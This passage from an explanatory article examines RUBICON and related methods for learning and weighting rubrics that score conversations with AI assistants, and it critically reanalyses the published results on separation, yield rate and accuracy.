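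RUBICON's full objective lacks this guarantee. Adding an item can increase the fit error, and an item can be more useful with another item than alone. Suppose a user's thanks reflect both success and politeness. Whether the user opened with a polite greeting may be unrelated to success, so an item about greetings would look useless alone. But if the rubric also includes an item about thanks, subtracting the greeting score could remove some of the effect of politeness and leave a better measure of success. A greedy loop may never select such a pair.

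### Saving calls to the judge

Before the greedy loop can start, the judge has to score every conversation on every item in the pool. For 100 items and 50 conversations, that is 5,000 scores, or 500 calls to the model if each prompt contains ten items. With 400 conversations, it is 40,000 scores. Selection then needs only arithmetic, so a developer can try different objectives, budgets and values of α with little extra computation.

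A developer should score the training conversations again with the finished rubric before setting the threshold, because items in the same prompt may influence each other's scores and the final rubric groups them differently from the pool.

Bandit algorithms try to save calls by spending fewer of them on weak candidates. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler with many machines has to learn which pays best without wasting too many coins on the others. RUBICON's selection step was inspired by Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, who used bandits to choose between prompts. In one of their algorithms, UCB, the program repeatedly tests the candidate with the highest value of

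average score so far + c × √(log t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of tests the candidate has had, and c controls how much the program explores. The second part is large for candidates with few tests, so the program tests them more before rejecting them.

Another algorithm, successive halving, tests all the candidates on a small sample, drops the worse half, and repeats. A developer might score 100 rubric items on ten conversations, the best 50 on ten more, and the best 25 on the remaining 30. That takes 2,250 scores, compared with 5,000 for scoring every item on all 50 conversations. But an item about a rare, serious fault may be dropped before the fault appears. If an assistant's failure to open a file affects one in ten poor conversations, there is a 59% chance that none of the first five poor conversations will include it.

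Pryzant and colleagues compared several bandit algorithms with splitting the same number of tests evenly among the prompts. With an average of 25 tests per prompt, the prompts UCB chose reached an F1 of 0.83 at detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules, and 0.66 at detecting false statements. The even split reached 0.77 and 0.59. Successive rejects, which drops the worst candidate after each round, reached 0.81 and 0.62.

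Pryzant and colleagues had expected successive rejects to do better than UCB, because UCB is designed to collect high scores throughout the search, whereas a developer cares only about which candidates are best at the end. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) also points out that algorithms like UCB are known to be inefficient for finding the best candidates. Pryzant and colleagues' results are averages of only three runs with an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so they do not settle which bandit to use.

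Biyani and colleagues tested UCB and a "brute force" method, which scored every item on every conversation, on RUBICON's pool. Both methods ranked items by the sum of their scores over a batch of conversations, which is a poor measure of usefulness. Suppose that, for all four conversations in the example, the judge strongly agrees that the assistant explains the error message. That item's scores add up to 40, compared with 25 for item A, but its separation is zero. Biyani and colleagues' loop did better than both methods, but this may be because it had a better objective, so we can learn little from the comparison about how well bandits search.

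A fairer test would give the bandit the same goal. It could score an item on one good and one poor conversation at a time and use the difference as the reward. It would still evaluate items individually, so it could pick duplicates. Biyani and colleagues consider scoring everything manageable for a few dozen conversations, and at that scale the savings from a bandit are probably not worth the lost information. A bandit becomes more attractive with thousands of conversations or an expensive judge.

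### Giving items different weights

RUBICON gives every item in the rubric the same weight. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that some items matter more than others, depending on the user and the conversation, and leave alternatives to future work.

Weighting all rubric items equally can give a worse response the higher score. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one response correctly names the capital of France and another gets it wrong. The wrong answer scores higher because it has a heading and a friendly closing, each of which counts as much as being correct. In a second example, a response wins because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping items, although the other response explains both sides of the question.

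#### Equal weights, unequal influence

Some items influence the total more than others, even when all weights are equal. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an item's "reward gain" as the judge's average score when the item is true minus its average score when the item is false. A judge may choose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" when asked whether the assistant gave a code fix, but choose answers near the middle of the scale when asked whether an explanation was clear. The code-fix item then has a larger gain and moves the total more.

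This also affects which items RUBICON selects. If the judge's errors are unrelated to quality, the separation of a SAT item is

separation = gain × (share of good conversations where the item is true − share of poor conversations where it is true)

Suppose one item is true of 70% of good conversations and 40% of poor ones, and has a gain of 10, so its separation is 3. Another is true of 80% and 30%, but has a gain of only 5, so its separation is 2.5. The greedy loop picks the first over the second, although the second differs more in how often it is true of the two groups.

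Rescaling the scores so that all items have the same gain can make rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tried this, using the true answers to calculate the gains. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that an item with a small gain needs a large multiplier, which also magnifies the judge's errors. A small gain may reflect uncertainty in the judge's scores, and it can be sensible for such an item to count for less.

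Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how much any one item could contribute to the difference between two responses. Their raw scores had no fixed limits, but RUBICON's scale already caps each item at 10 points, so a single item is probably less likely to dominate there. Mistral-7B is also a small model, and a stronger judge may have more even gains.

#### Weights without labels

Yang and colleagues set weights by asking a language model which item in each pair matters more. They ask about each pair in both orders and count the answer only if it is the same both times. They then represent each preference as a fixed ratio, such as 2 to 1, and use a standard calculation to find the weights that best fit all the ratios. If too many answers contradict each other, they have the model reconsider them. Twenty items require 380 questions per round, but a rubric that stays the same needs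 to be weighted only once.

These weights outperformed equal ones on six benchmarks of human preferences between responses. However, they account for importance better than for overlap between items. Suppose the model rates item B twice as important as item A. If the rubric contains only these two, B gets two-thirds of the weight. If it also contains C, a paraphrase of B that the model rates as equally important, A gets 20% and B and C get 40% each, so the same fault now has 80% of the weight. The model is given the whole rubric, so it might adjust its ratings for the overlap, but the calculation does not require it to.

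#### Weights learned from labels

*AutoMetrics* learns weights from human feedback. In its standard setup, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, have a language model create 17 judges for a task, including ten that each score a single criterion from 1 to 5. They add existing metrics from a library of 48 and use a search step to narrow the pool to 30. Then they put all the scores on a common scale and fit a partial least squares regression, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most closely with the human labels:

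choose w to maximise covariance(Xw, y)²

X is the table of scores, y is the list of human labels, and w is the list of weights, whose squares must add up to 1. The program keeps the five metrics with the largest absolute weights and refits the regression. It then drops any metric written by the language model that has a negative weight, because the model's metrics are supposed to rise with quality. In one test, this left only three metrics. The rule removes metrics that get a negative weight by accident, but it would also remove an item like the greeting one described above, which helps only when its score is subtracted.

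Ryan and colleagues chose partial least squares because it can handle many overlapping metrics and few labels. Ordinary regression becomes unstable in this situation and may give one metric a large positive weight and a paraphrase of it a large negative one. But in the version they describe, each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the labels, so the first stage ranks metrics one by one, as separation does, and does not check whether two of them measure the same thing.

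Their published results include a likely case of this. The two metrics with the largest weights for travel plans are "Cultural and Local Integration" (0.196) and "Cultural and Local Experiences" (0.193). Both reward local food, traditions and activities, so a plan that neglects these loses points twice.

Correlation still has an advantage over separation because it accounts for how much an item's scores vary within each group. In the example with four conversations, items A and C have the same separation, but A has a correlation of 0.89 with the labels and C only 0.67, because most of C's separation comes from one extreme score. Ryan and colleagues' method would therefore keep A and B if limited to two items. However, an exact copy of B would get the same weight as B.

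The best number of items also depends on the task. Ryan and colleagues tried keeping 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 metrics on five tasks. One was best for rating the helpfulness of chatbot replies, ten for simplified sentences, and twenty for travel plans and code suggestions. They settled on five as a compromise that limits how many metrics have to be run. On the three tasks where they varied the number of labels, performance levelled off at about 80 labels. With fewer labels, the weights changed a lot from one sample to another, a good reason to keep equal weights when only a few dozen labels are available.

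Learned weights are also easy to misread. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) shows that a regression can give different weights to two criteria that matter equally. Suppose a debugging conversation is good only if the assistant both finds the cause and supplies a fix. In a sample of twelve conversations, the assistant does both in four, does neither in four, only supplies a fix in three, and only finds the cause in one. Ordinary regression gives a weight of 0.68 to finding the cause and 0.32 to supplying a fix, only because the sample has more conversations with just a fix than with just the cause. A team relying on these weights might neglect fixes, even though every good conversation needs one.

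### Selecting whole sets of criteria

*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method, AutoCalibrate, which treats a whole set of scoring criteria as one candidate instead of adding up separate items. GPT-4 drafts many sets from different samples of texts that experts have scored. The judge then uses each set to give each text a single score, and the program keeps the sets whose scores correlate best with the experts'. GPT-4 then sees examples where a set's scores differed greatly from the experts' and revises the criteria. The program picks the best set from the originals and the revisions.

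Because the test applies to the whole set of criteria, a duplicate criterion gets no automatic credit, and the judge can consider how criteria interact. For instance, it can treat a fix as worthless if it addresses the wrong cause. However, a developer cannot tell how much each criterion contributed to a score, or replace a bad one without testing the set again.

On news summaries, AutoCalibrate raised GPT-4's average correlation with experts from 0.58 to 0.64. The baseline was GPT-4 without criteria, so part of the gain may come from having criteria at all rather than from selecting them. To find out whether selection is worth the effort, a developer could also test criteria that GPT-4 drafted but nobody selected.

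## What did the debugging-assistant experiment show?

Biyani and colleagues tested RUBICON on 50 conversations with a debugging assistant. Its rubric classified 38 of them correctly, no more than a rubric an engineer had adapted by hand, but it produced a much larger gap between the scores of good and bad conversations. GPT-4, now an older model, did all the drafting and judging, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

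### The conversations and their labels

The assistant helps programmers debug C# code in Microsoft's Visual Studio. It can see the error message, the current file and the chain of function calls that led to the error. The researchers collected 127 conversations over 30 days and dropped 27 because of logging problems and corrupted data.

Two of the researchers labelled the remaining 100 conversations as good or poor. They labelled 20 together to settle what to look for, then another 20 separately. The raw agreement of 0.85 discussed earlier comes from this second set, which is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 0.95. Only one of them labelled each of the other 60, though they discussed doubtful cases.

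If the annotators disagree on about 15% of conversations, even a perfect copy of one annotator's judgment would match the other's labels only about 85% of the time. The developers who had the bugs might also have judged the conversations differently from the annotators. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026), annotators chose between pairs of chatbot replies to programming questions. Their majority choice matched the original user's on only 70% of 30 pairs.

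The 50 held-out conversations may not have been a fully independent test. Two of the researchers wrote the instructions in RUBICON's prompts, and if they were the same two who had labelled the conversations, they had already read the test set.

### Yield rate

Some conversations are hard even for people to classify, so Biyani and colleagues also measured how many a rubric could label with confidence. They used two cut-offs, a technique also found in fraud detection. Conversations above the upper cut-off are labelled good, those below the lower one are labelled poor, and those in between get no label. The aim is for more than 90% of the labels of each kind to be correct.

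yield rate = conversations outside the undecided window / all test conversations

A yield rate of 84% means that 42 of the 50 test conversations get a label. An accurate rubric can still have a low yield rate if the scores of good and poor conversations overlap over a wide range.

### RUBICON against three other rubrics

The researchers compared RUBICON with three alternative rubrics, each with ten SAT and ten DSAT items. The first was the rubric that SPUR had produced for Bing Copilot, which answers general questions. An engineer who worked on the Visual Studio assistant made the second by intuition, replacing seven of the Bing items with items about debugging. The researchers produced the third by running SPUR on their own training conversations.

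The published figures are percentages, but each class has 25 conversations, so they convert to exact counts. The last two columns show how many conversations each rubric classified as good.

| Rubric | Separation | Yield rate | Accuracy | Good conversations passed | Poor conversations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 11.0 | 58% | 70% | 22 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Bing, adapted by an engineer | 11.3 | 64% | 76% | 22 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
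| SPUR, retrained | 3.0 | 28% | 58% | 19 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| RUBICON | 27.4 | 84% | 76% | 24 of 25 | 11 of 25 |

RUBICON and the engineer's rubric tied at 38 correct verdicts. RUBICON passed two more good conversations than the engineer's rubric, but also two more poor ones. Each accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 86%, so a test of this size could easily miss a real difference between them. Only one engineer took part, and another might have done better or worse. Still, replacing seven items by hand is much less work than building a system to draft and select them.

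RUBICON's advantage was in separation and yield. Separation may matter more than accuracy to a team comparing two versions of an assistant. RUBICON passed 96% of good conversations and 44% of poor ones, so if a new version raised the true share of good conversations from 50% to 60%, the share that pass would rise only from 70% to about 75%. The average NetSAT would rise by 2.7 points. How easily a team could detect these changes depends on how much scores vary within each group, which Biyani and colleagues do not report.

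### How much of the gain came from the scoring scale?

In their announcement, Biyani and colleagues credit RUBICON with an 18% increase in accuracy over SPUR, which is the 18-percentage-point difference between 58% and 76%. However, the judge scored SPUR's items with numeric ratings and RUBICON's with the five-point agreement scale, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the items' quality from that of the scale.

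An April 2024 manuscript by Biyani and colleagues includes a test that separates the two, which they left out of the published paper. They took the retrained SPUR rubric and changed only how the judge scored it:

| How the judge scored SPUR's items | Separation | Yield rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric ratings | 3.0 | 28% | 58% |
| Five-point agreement | 14.5 | 48% | 70% |
| Five-point agreement, with instructions about debugging | 16.1 | 58% | 80% |

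With the last method, which RUBICON also uses, SPUR's items classified 40 of the 50 conversations correctly, two more than RUBICON's. SPUR's items classified four good conversations as poor and six poor ones as good. The two-conversation difference could be due to chance, but the test provides no evidence that RUBICON's items are more accurate than SPUR's.

RUBICON still had a clear lead in separation and yield. With the same scoring method, its separation was 1.7 times as high as SPUR's. The paper's claim that it was nine times as high as the alternatives' is true only of SPUR with numeric ratings. More than half of the original gap between the two rubrics came from the way the judge scored the items. Changing the scale and telling the judge about the task may therefore be a good first step for a developer with an existing rubric, since neither requires new items.

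### What did the prompts and the selection rule contribute?

Biyani and colleagues also removed parts of RUBICON's drafting prompts and tried other selection rules on the full candidate pool. In the table, "conversation principles" means Grice's maxims and the instructions about the user's and assistant's shared responsibility.

| Version | Separation | Yield rate | Accuracy | Good conversations passed | Poor conversations passed |
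|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RUBICON | 27.4 | 84% | 76% | 24 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| *Changes to the prompts* | | | | | |
| No conversation principles | 23.7 | 72% | 64% | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| No debugging instructions | 17.9 | 66% | 52% | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Neither | 15.7 | 62% | 50% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| *Changes to the selection rule* | | | | | |
| UCB bandit | 23.6 | 68% | 72% | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
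| Brute force | 24.2 | 74% | 74% | 23 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Separation only | 29.7 | 74% | 76% | 23 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

#### The prompts

The debugging instructions seem to have mattered most. Without them, the rubric rejected only one poor conversation, and with neither part of the prompts it passed all 50. The researchers suggest that the items became so general that they applied to good and poor conversations alike.

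That cannot be the whole explanation, because the rubric without either part still had a separation of 15.7, meaning it gave good conversations higher scores on average. It passed everything because every test conversation scored above the threshold, which the researchers had calculated from the training conversations. SPUR's items had almost the same separation (16.1) and yield (58%) when the judge used the five-point scale with debugging instructions, yet their accuracy was 80%. A badly placed threshold, rather than worse items, may therefore explain much of the fall in accuracy from 76% to 50%. The fall in separation, from 27.4 to 15.7, is better evidence that the prompts improved the items.

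#### The selection rule

Changing the selection rule made much less difference. All four rules led to between 36 and 38 correctly classified conversations. Selecting by separation alone gave a slightly larger separation than the full method, as expected, since separation was its only criterion. Adding the sharpness term raised the yield from 37 conversations to 42 but left accuracy unchanged.

Even the brute-force rule, which ignores separation, got 37 right. Perhaps most items in the pool were good enough that the choice hardly mattered. Testing a random selection from the same pool would have helped check this, but the researchers did not report doing so, and the experiment therefore does not show how much selection helps.

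### Can the rubric label 84% of conversations with 90% precision?

In the announcement, Biyani and colleagues describe RUBICON's precision as near-perfect in 84% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, in which 24 good and 11 poor conversations were above the learned threshold, and 1 good and 14 poor ones were below it.

The undecided window can't include this threshold if more than 90% of the conversations above the window are good. At most two of those conversations could be poor, because 24 out of 26 is 92% but 24 out of 27 is only 89%. At least nine of the 11 poor conversations that passed would then have to be in the window, which holds only eight conversations.

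The numbers miss by as little as one conversation only in the extreme case where the window contains no good conversations. If it contained four good and four poor conversations from above the threshold, 20 of the 27 left above the window (74%) would be good.

There are several possible explanations:

- **Both cut-offs were above the learned threshold.** In that case, the threshold was too low and the rubric could have done better than 76%. At most four of the 42 labels would be wrong, and a single threshold at one edge of the window would classify at least 42 of the 50 conversations correctly, or 84%. But the researchers would have needed the test labels to find these cut-offs, and a developer has no such labels for new conversations.
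- **The cut-offs came from the training conversations.** The rubric could then label 84% of the test conversations, but fewer than 90% of those labels might be correct.
- **"Precision" meant something else.** In one place the published paper defines it as recall, and high recall does not guarantee that a "good" label is correct.

The same problem affects the rubric without either part of the prompts. Its yield was 62% even though it put all 50 conversations on the same side of its threshold. If that yield is correct in the usual sense of precision, a better threshold would have raised the rubric's accuracy from 50% to at least 76%.

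The 84% is therefore not a safe estimate of what share of new conversations RUBICON can label reliably. To get one, a developer should set both cut-offs on the training conversations, apply them unchanged to held-out ones, and report the precision on each side along with the yield.

### Caveats and use at Microsoft

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are subjective and that the data come from one assistant over one month. They also never checked the judge's answers on individual items against human answers. The total score could track the labels even if the judge often misread particular items, so developers who use those items to decide what to fix could fix the wrong thing. The debugging instructions may not suit other tasks, so a team with a different assistant would have to write its own. Changing the judge model could also shift the scores, so a team that does this should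 rescore old conversations before comparing them with new ones.

The RUBICON paper reports that Microsoft has used the method to monitor two coding assistants "with promising results", but gives no figures for how well it worked. Developers changed the debugging assistant in response to particular rubric items, which suggests that the items helped them find faults but does not show whether users benefited.

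### Later work

There seems to be no published replication of the experiment. The closest reuse of RUBICON is in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with RUBICON. It presents ConDABench, a set of data-analysis tasks in which an AI assistant talks to a simulated user. Its scoring of these conversations keeps the idea of SAT and DSAT items but drops most of the rest of RUBICON.

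People gave reasons for accepting or rejecting conversations, and the team settled on six rubric items after discussion. The satisfaction (SAT) items ask whether the assistant sought clarification, explained its steps and offered an insight. The dissatisfaction (DSAT) items cover repetition, failure to follow an instruction and unnecessary work. GPT-4o scored each item on a three-point scale, and a logistic regression fitted to 39 good and 41 poor conversations combined the scores.

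The result had an F1 of 0.75. Calling all 80 conversations good would give 0.66, so the improvement is modest. The corresponding figures in RUBICON's test are 0.80 and 0.67. These numbers do not show which approach is better, because the conversations, judges and labels all differ. Dutta and colleagues do not make clear whether they calculated the F1 on conversations that were not used to fit the regression.

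Other teams may learn more from how the conversations were labeled. Three data-analysis experts rated conversations from 1 to 5, and at first their ratings correlated at only 0.57. After they discussed their disagreements, the correlation on a new sample rose to 0.79. A team that skips this discussion may fit its rubric to one annotator's habits.

*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* covers far more data, about 38,000 real conversations with coding agents. Its results support Biyani and colleagues' decision to use real conversations. The researchers trained models to predict whether an agent's work would succeed. Models trained only on benchmark tasks did slightly worse than guessing on real work. Given one successful and one unsuccessful piece of work, they scored the successful one higher 45–48% of the time.

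A newer judge might do better than GPT-4 on RUBICON's test, but this is not certain. Mittal and colleagues compared 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with developers' choices between two AI responses. They excluded cases where a judge's choice changed when the order of the responses was swapped. Even so, the best judges agreed with developers only 68% of the time on code completions, 67% on chat replies and 56% on edits, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges were not given a rubric or shown how the developer reacted, so their task was in some ways harder than scoring a whole conversation. Stronger models are also now available.

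## How do learned rubrics compare with general-purpose conversation metrics?

A developer can apply a general-purpose metric to any conversation without collecting labels. Learning a rubric takes labels and many calls to a model, so it is worth the effort only if the rubric predicts quality noticeably better. Learned criteria usually outperform older automatic metrics, but they are often only slightly better than a good language model that gives a single overall score. Other methods that learn from labels have outperformed SPUR in several tests.

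### What the alternatives measure

The oldest alternative compares the assistant's words with a reference answer. BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, counts how many of a response's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. If the reference is "Check whether the method returns null," the bad advice "Check whether the method returns zero" shares five of its six words, while the nearly correct "See if you get an empty result" shares none. Open conversation allows many good answers, so overlap metrics often track human judgment poorly, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) points out. On three dialogue collections in *DRE* (2025), BLEU and the similar metrics ROUGE and METEOR had correlations below 0.4 with human scores, while most language-model judges had correlations above 0.6.

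Conventional metrics sometimes beat LLM judges, as they clearly did at rating short summaries of code in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), though even they stayed below 0.5. But overlap metrics need a reference answer, which a live conversation with an assistant rarely has.

USR and FED, both from 2020, score conversations without comparing replies to a reference answer. USR uses a language model trained on dialogues to estimate how well a reply fits, for instance by distinguishing real replies from random ones. FED uses a dialogue model to calculate how likely different reactions are to come next, and the score rises if an interested reaction is more likely than a confused one. Both can detect an incoherent or dull conversation, but neither checks whether the assistant's help worked, for example whether the user's program now runs.

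A more recent option is to ask a language model for one overall score. The score's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of conversation. In *ChatChecker* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.68 on 125 everyday chats, but at only 0.22 to 0.27 on three collections of task-oriented conversations. A judge that does well on small talk may be a poor choice for a booking assistant. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) found that language models closely matched human raters on qualities such as coherence and consistency with a persona. A reader can check those qualities in the text, but satisfaction also depends on what the user wanted.

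In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to rate 1,636 long conversations between strangers, who had reported afterwards how well the conversations went. The best correlation between a model's ratings and these reports was 0.32. They also collected 200 voice calls in which people booked or changed a flight, mostly with AI systems. Assuming that the shorter of two calls was more successful gave the right answer 65% of the time. No model did better, while people agreed with one another 84% of the time. The models had at most about 30 billion parameters, so the largest current ones might do better. Still, anyone testing a metric or a learned rubric should first check whether it beats conversation length.

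A fixed generic rubric replaces the overall score with questions that suit any conversation, such as whether the answers were relevant and concise.

Satisfaction classifiers and reward models learn from labels but don't produce rubric items that people can read. A classifier converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and learns which numbers go with satisfied users. USDA (2022) also models the order of dialogue acts, such as requests and confirmations. ASAP (2023) adds a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily changes the chance of later ones, so a recent failure can affect the current satisfaction estimate. A reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that people prefer, usually to train other language models.

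### SPUR's results from 2024

Lin and colleagues compared SPUR with several of these methods on Copilot and three task-oriented collections. They used about 400 Copilot conversations for training and roughly 60 to 80 from each of the others. The table shows F1, weighted by class size. (They published more than one version of this test, so the figures for GPT-4 given earlier differ somewhat.)

| Method | Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
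|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 77.4 | 63.2 | 75.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 74.1 | 61.7 | 75.6 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, a few examples | 57.2 | 44.2 | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| Linear model on embeddings | 66.8 | 31.2 | 42.9 | 33.9 |
| ASAP | 57.0 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| USDA | 41.0 | 30.9 | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| Reward model | 17.8 | 31.7 | 47.3 | 42.6 |

SPUR's largest leads are less impressive than they look. If a program gives every conversation the same verdict, and a share p of the conversations deserves it, then

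accuracy = p, weighted precision = p², weighted F1 = 2p² / (1 + p)

ASAP's accuracy on Copilot was 69.5%, for which the formulas give a precision of 48.3% and an F1 of 57.0. Both match the published figures exactly, so ASAP seems to have put every conversation in the larger class. The reward model's accuracy of 34.6% implies an F1 of 17.8, which also matches, so it seems to have put every conversation in the smaller class. (The implied class shares add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because the test samples differed.) GPT-4 without examples shows the same pattern on ReDial.

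ASAP and USDA had the same accuracy and apparently learned nothing useful from 400 Copilot conversations. The simpler linear model did learn from them, and its F1 was about 10 points higher than ASAP's. The reward model's threshold was probably wrong, and its scores might still have ranked the conversations sensibly. Microsoft attributes the poor result to training on feedback from people other than the user, which may be true but can't be established from this test.

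Comparing SPUR with GPT-4 without examples is more informative. SPUR was 3.3 points ahead on Copilot, 1.5 ahead on MWOZ and 0.4 behind on SGD. It led by 21 points on ReDial, but GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on that dataset, and ASAP came within 2.4 points of SPUR. These results predate current models, which would probably improve both SPUR and judging without examples.

#### Borrowed rubrics

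Lin and colleagues also applied the Copilot rubric to the other three systems, then relearned the rubric for each. Relearning raised F1 by 20.8% on MWOZ, 9.5% on SGD and 9.2% on ReDial. These gains imply that the Copilot rubric scored at most about 52 on MWOZ and 69 on SGD, well below GPT-4 without a learned rubric, so a rubric from another product can be worse than none. RUBICON also achieved much larger separation on debugging conversations than the Bing rubric did, which further supports learning rubric items for the task at hand.

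#### More labels

SPUR led when labelled Copilot conversations were scarce, but the linear model on embeddings overtook it as their number increased, up to 90,000. A model that combined embeddings with the rubric scores did best, so the rubric items added information that the embeddings lacked. Lin and colleagues did not relearn SPUR's items with more than 10,000 conversations because of the cost.

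### Turning items into cheap classifiers

By early 2024, people had held more than 5 billion conversations with Copilot, far too many to score with GPT-4. Lin and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers to copy GPT-4's answers on single items, a technique called distillation:

1. GPT-4 decides whether one item is true of each of 100,000 conversations.
2. An embedding model converts each conversation into a list of numbers, e.
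3. A logistic regression learns from 80,000 of them. It finds weights w and a constant b so that 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b))) approximates the probability that GPT-4 would say yes.
4. The other 20,000 conversations show how well the classifier reproduces GPT-4's answers.

Once an item has been distilled into a classifier, scoring a new conversation takes only an embedding and a weighted sum. Lin and colleagues distilled two items, one about gratitude and one about negative feedback, and used the classifiers in their week-long comparison of thumbs and written feedback.

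This test measures agreement with GPT-4, not with users, so a classifier can copy GPT-4's mistakes and still do well. The two items also depend mainly on what the user writes. An item such as "the assistant proposes a fix before finding the cause" depends on the order of events, which a single embedding of the whole conversation may not preserve. Lin and colleagues say the approach needs more thorough study.

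A later experiment suggests that a model trained to copy a judge can be nearly as accurate as the judge in a narrow domain. In *Interpretable Satisfaction Modeling in Sales Dialogues*, Krawczyk, Kasicka and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rate 5,200 simulated sales conversations, then trained two models on its ratings. One read the text, and the other used 91 features, such as the share of offers that the customer accepted. On 104 conversations that people had also rated, both had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human scores, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen judge. The second model's scores were easier to explain. However, another language model played the customers, and real customers may behave less predictably.

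### Combining several answers

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) tests whether answers to separate questions contain information that an overall score lacks. It uses nine handwritten questions, eight on qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations, and one on overall satisfaction. The experiment therefore tests how to combine rubric items but not how to draft them.

For each question, GPT-3.5 gave a probability for every possible answer. A small neural network used all these probabilities to predict how a particular annotator would rate the conversation from 1 to 4. Some of its weights applied to all annotators, and others were specific to each annotator. Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings of 250 simulated IT-help conversations and tested it on 223 real ones. Error here is the root mean squared error, which penalizes large mistakes more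 heavily.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average rating | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's overall score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The overall score, adjusted to each annotator | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine answers combined | 0.42 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5's overall score was less accurate than always guessing the average, while the combined answers had about half the error of that guess. Part of the improvement came from learning the annotators' habits. Without the annotator-specific weights, the error was 0.60 and the correlation 0.20.

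The low correlations are hard to reconcile with such a large fall in error. On the simulated conversations, the error was 0.40, compared with 0.82 for guessing the average. A reduction that large would require a correlation of at least 0.87 across all ratings, but the published correlation is 0.40. Hashemi and colleagues may have calculated a correlation for each annotator and averaged the results. If so, the network was much better at predicting how generous an annotator was than at ranking the conversations that one annotator had rated.

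Questions that the judge answers badly can still help when combined with others. GPT-3.5's answers about the conversation's efficiency correlated at only 0.06 with the annotators' answers, yet removing this question cut the final correlation from 0.35 to 0.16. The correlation rose to 0.72 when the network also received the annotators' answers to the eight specific questions, so the questions covered most of what mattered, and the main limit was GPT-3.5's ability to answer them.

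### Generated criteria against existing metrics

AutoMetrics, which learns weights for generated and existing metrics, provides a broader test. Ryan and colleagues compared it with the best of their 48 existing metrics for each task and with an overall score from Qwen3-32B as judge. The figures are Kendall correlations, which depend on how often two rankings put a pair of examples in the same order and tend to be lower than ordinary correlations.

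| Task | Best existing metric | Judge's overall score | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code completions | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

For chatbot helpfulness, the three were nearly tied. Suitable metrics already exist for this common task, so a developer would gain little from learning new ones. The advantage was larger for product descriptions and travel plans, which no existing metric was designed to assess. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, however, AutoMetrics failed completely on travel plans (−0.03), where it had only 37 training examples.

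On development data, Ryan and colleagues also tested existing and generated metrics separately. Existing metrics did better for chatbot helpfulness (0.38 against 0.31) and slightly better for code, while generated metrics did better for travel plans (0.43 against 0.26) and product descriptions (0.50 against 0.39). When a developer has fewer than 80 labels, AutoMetrics uses only generated metrics, because some of the existing ones will fit so few labels by chance. Ryan and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on the labels, but it did poorly on most tasks.

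### Reward models trained on a product's own users

Reward models look better in more recent evidence than they did in SPUR's test. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used logs from a large Chinese assistant to test whether models could predict users' reactions to 2,000 responses, half of them good and half poor. All 26 prompted language models were too lenient. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good responses but only 62% of the poor ones. A reward model trained on feedback from the assistant's users recognised 82% of the good responses and 72% of the poor ones. Its overall accuracy was only slightly higher, 77.2% against 75.3%, but it would be more useful to a team looking for failures.

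The lead was much larger when the task was to predict which of two responses a user preferred. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei et al., 2026) used 800 such pairs from the logs of a Chinese assistant. Prompted judges were right 55–65% of the time and a general-purpose reward model 57%. A reward model trained on cases where users had asked for a new response reached 77%. Most of the gain came from training the model to compare two responses directly, since a model trained on the same cases that scored each response separately reached only 60%.

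These reward models may have done well partly because they were trained on the same kind of feedback that the test used. They also do not break their scores down into items that a developer could act on. A model that directly compares two responses is better suited to choosing between two versions of an assistant than to monitoring, where each conversation needs its own score.

### Scoring each turn

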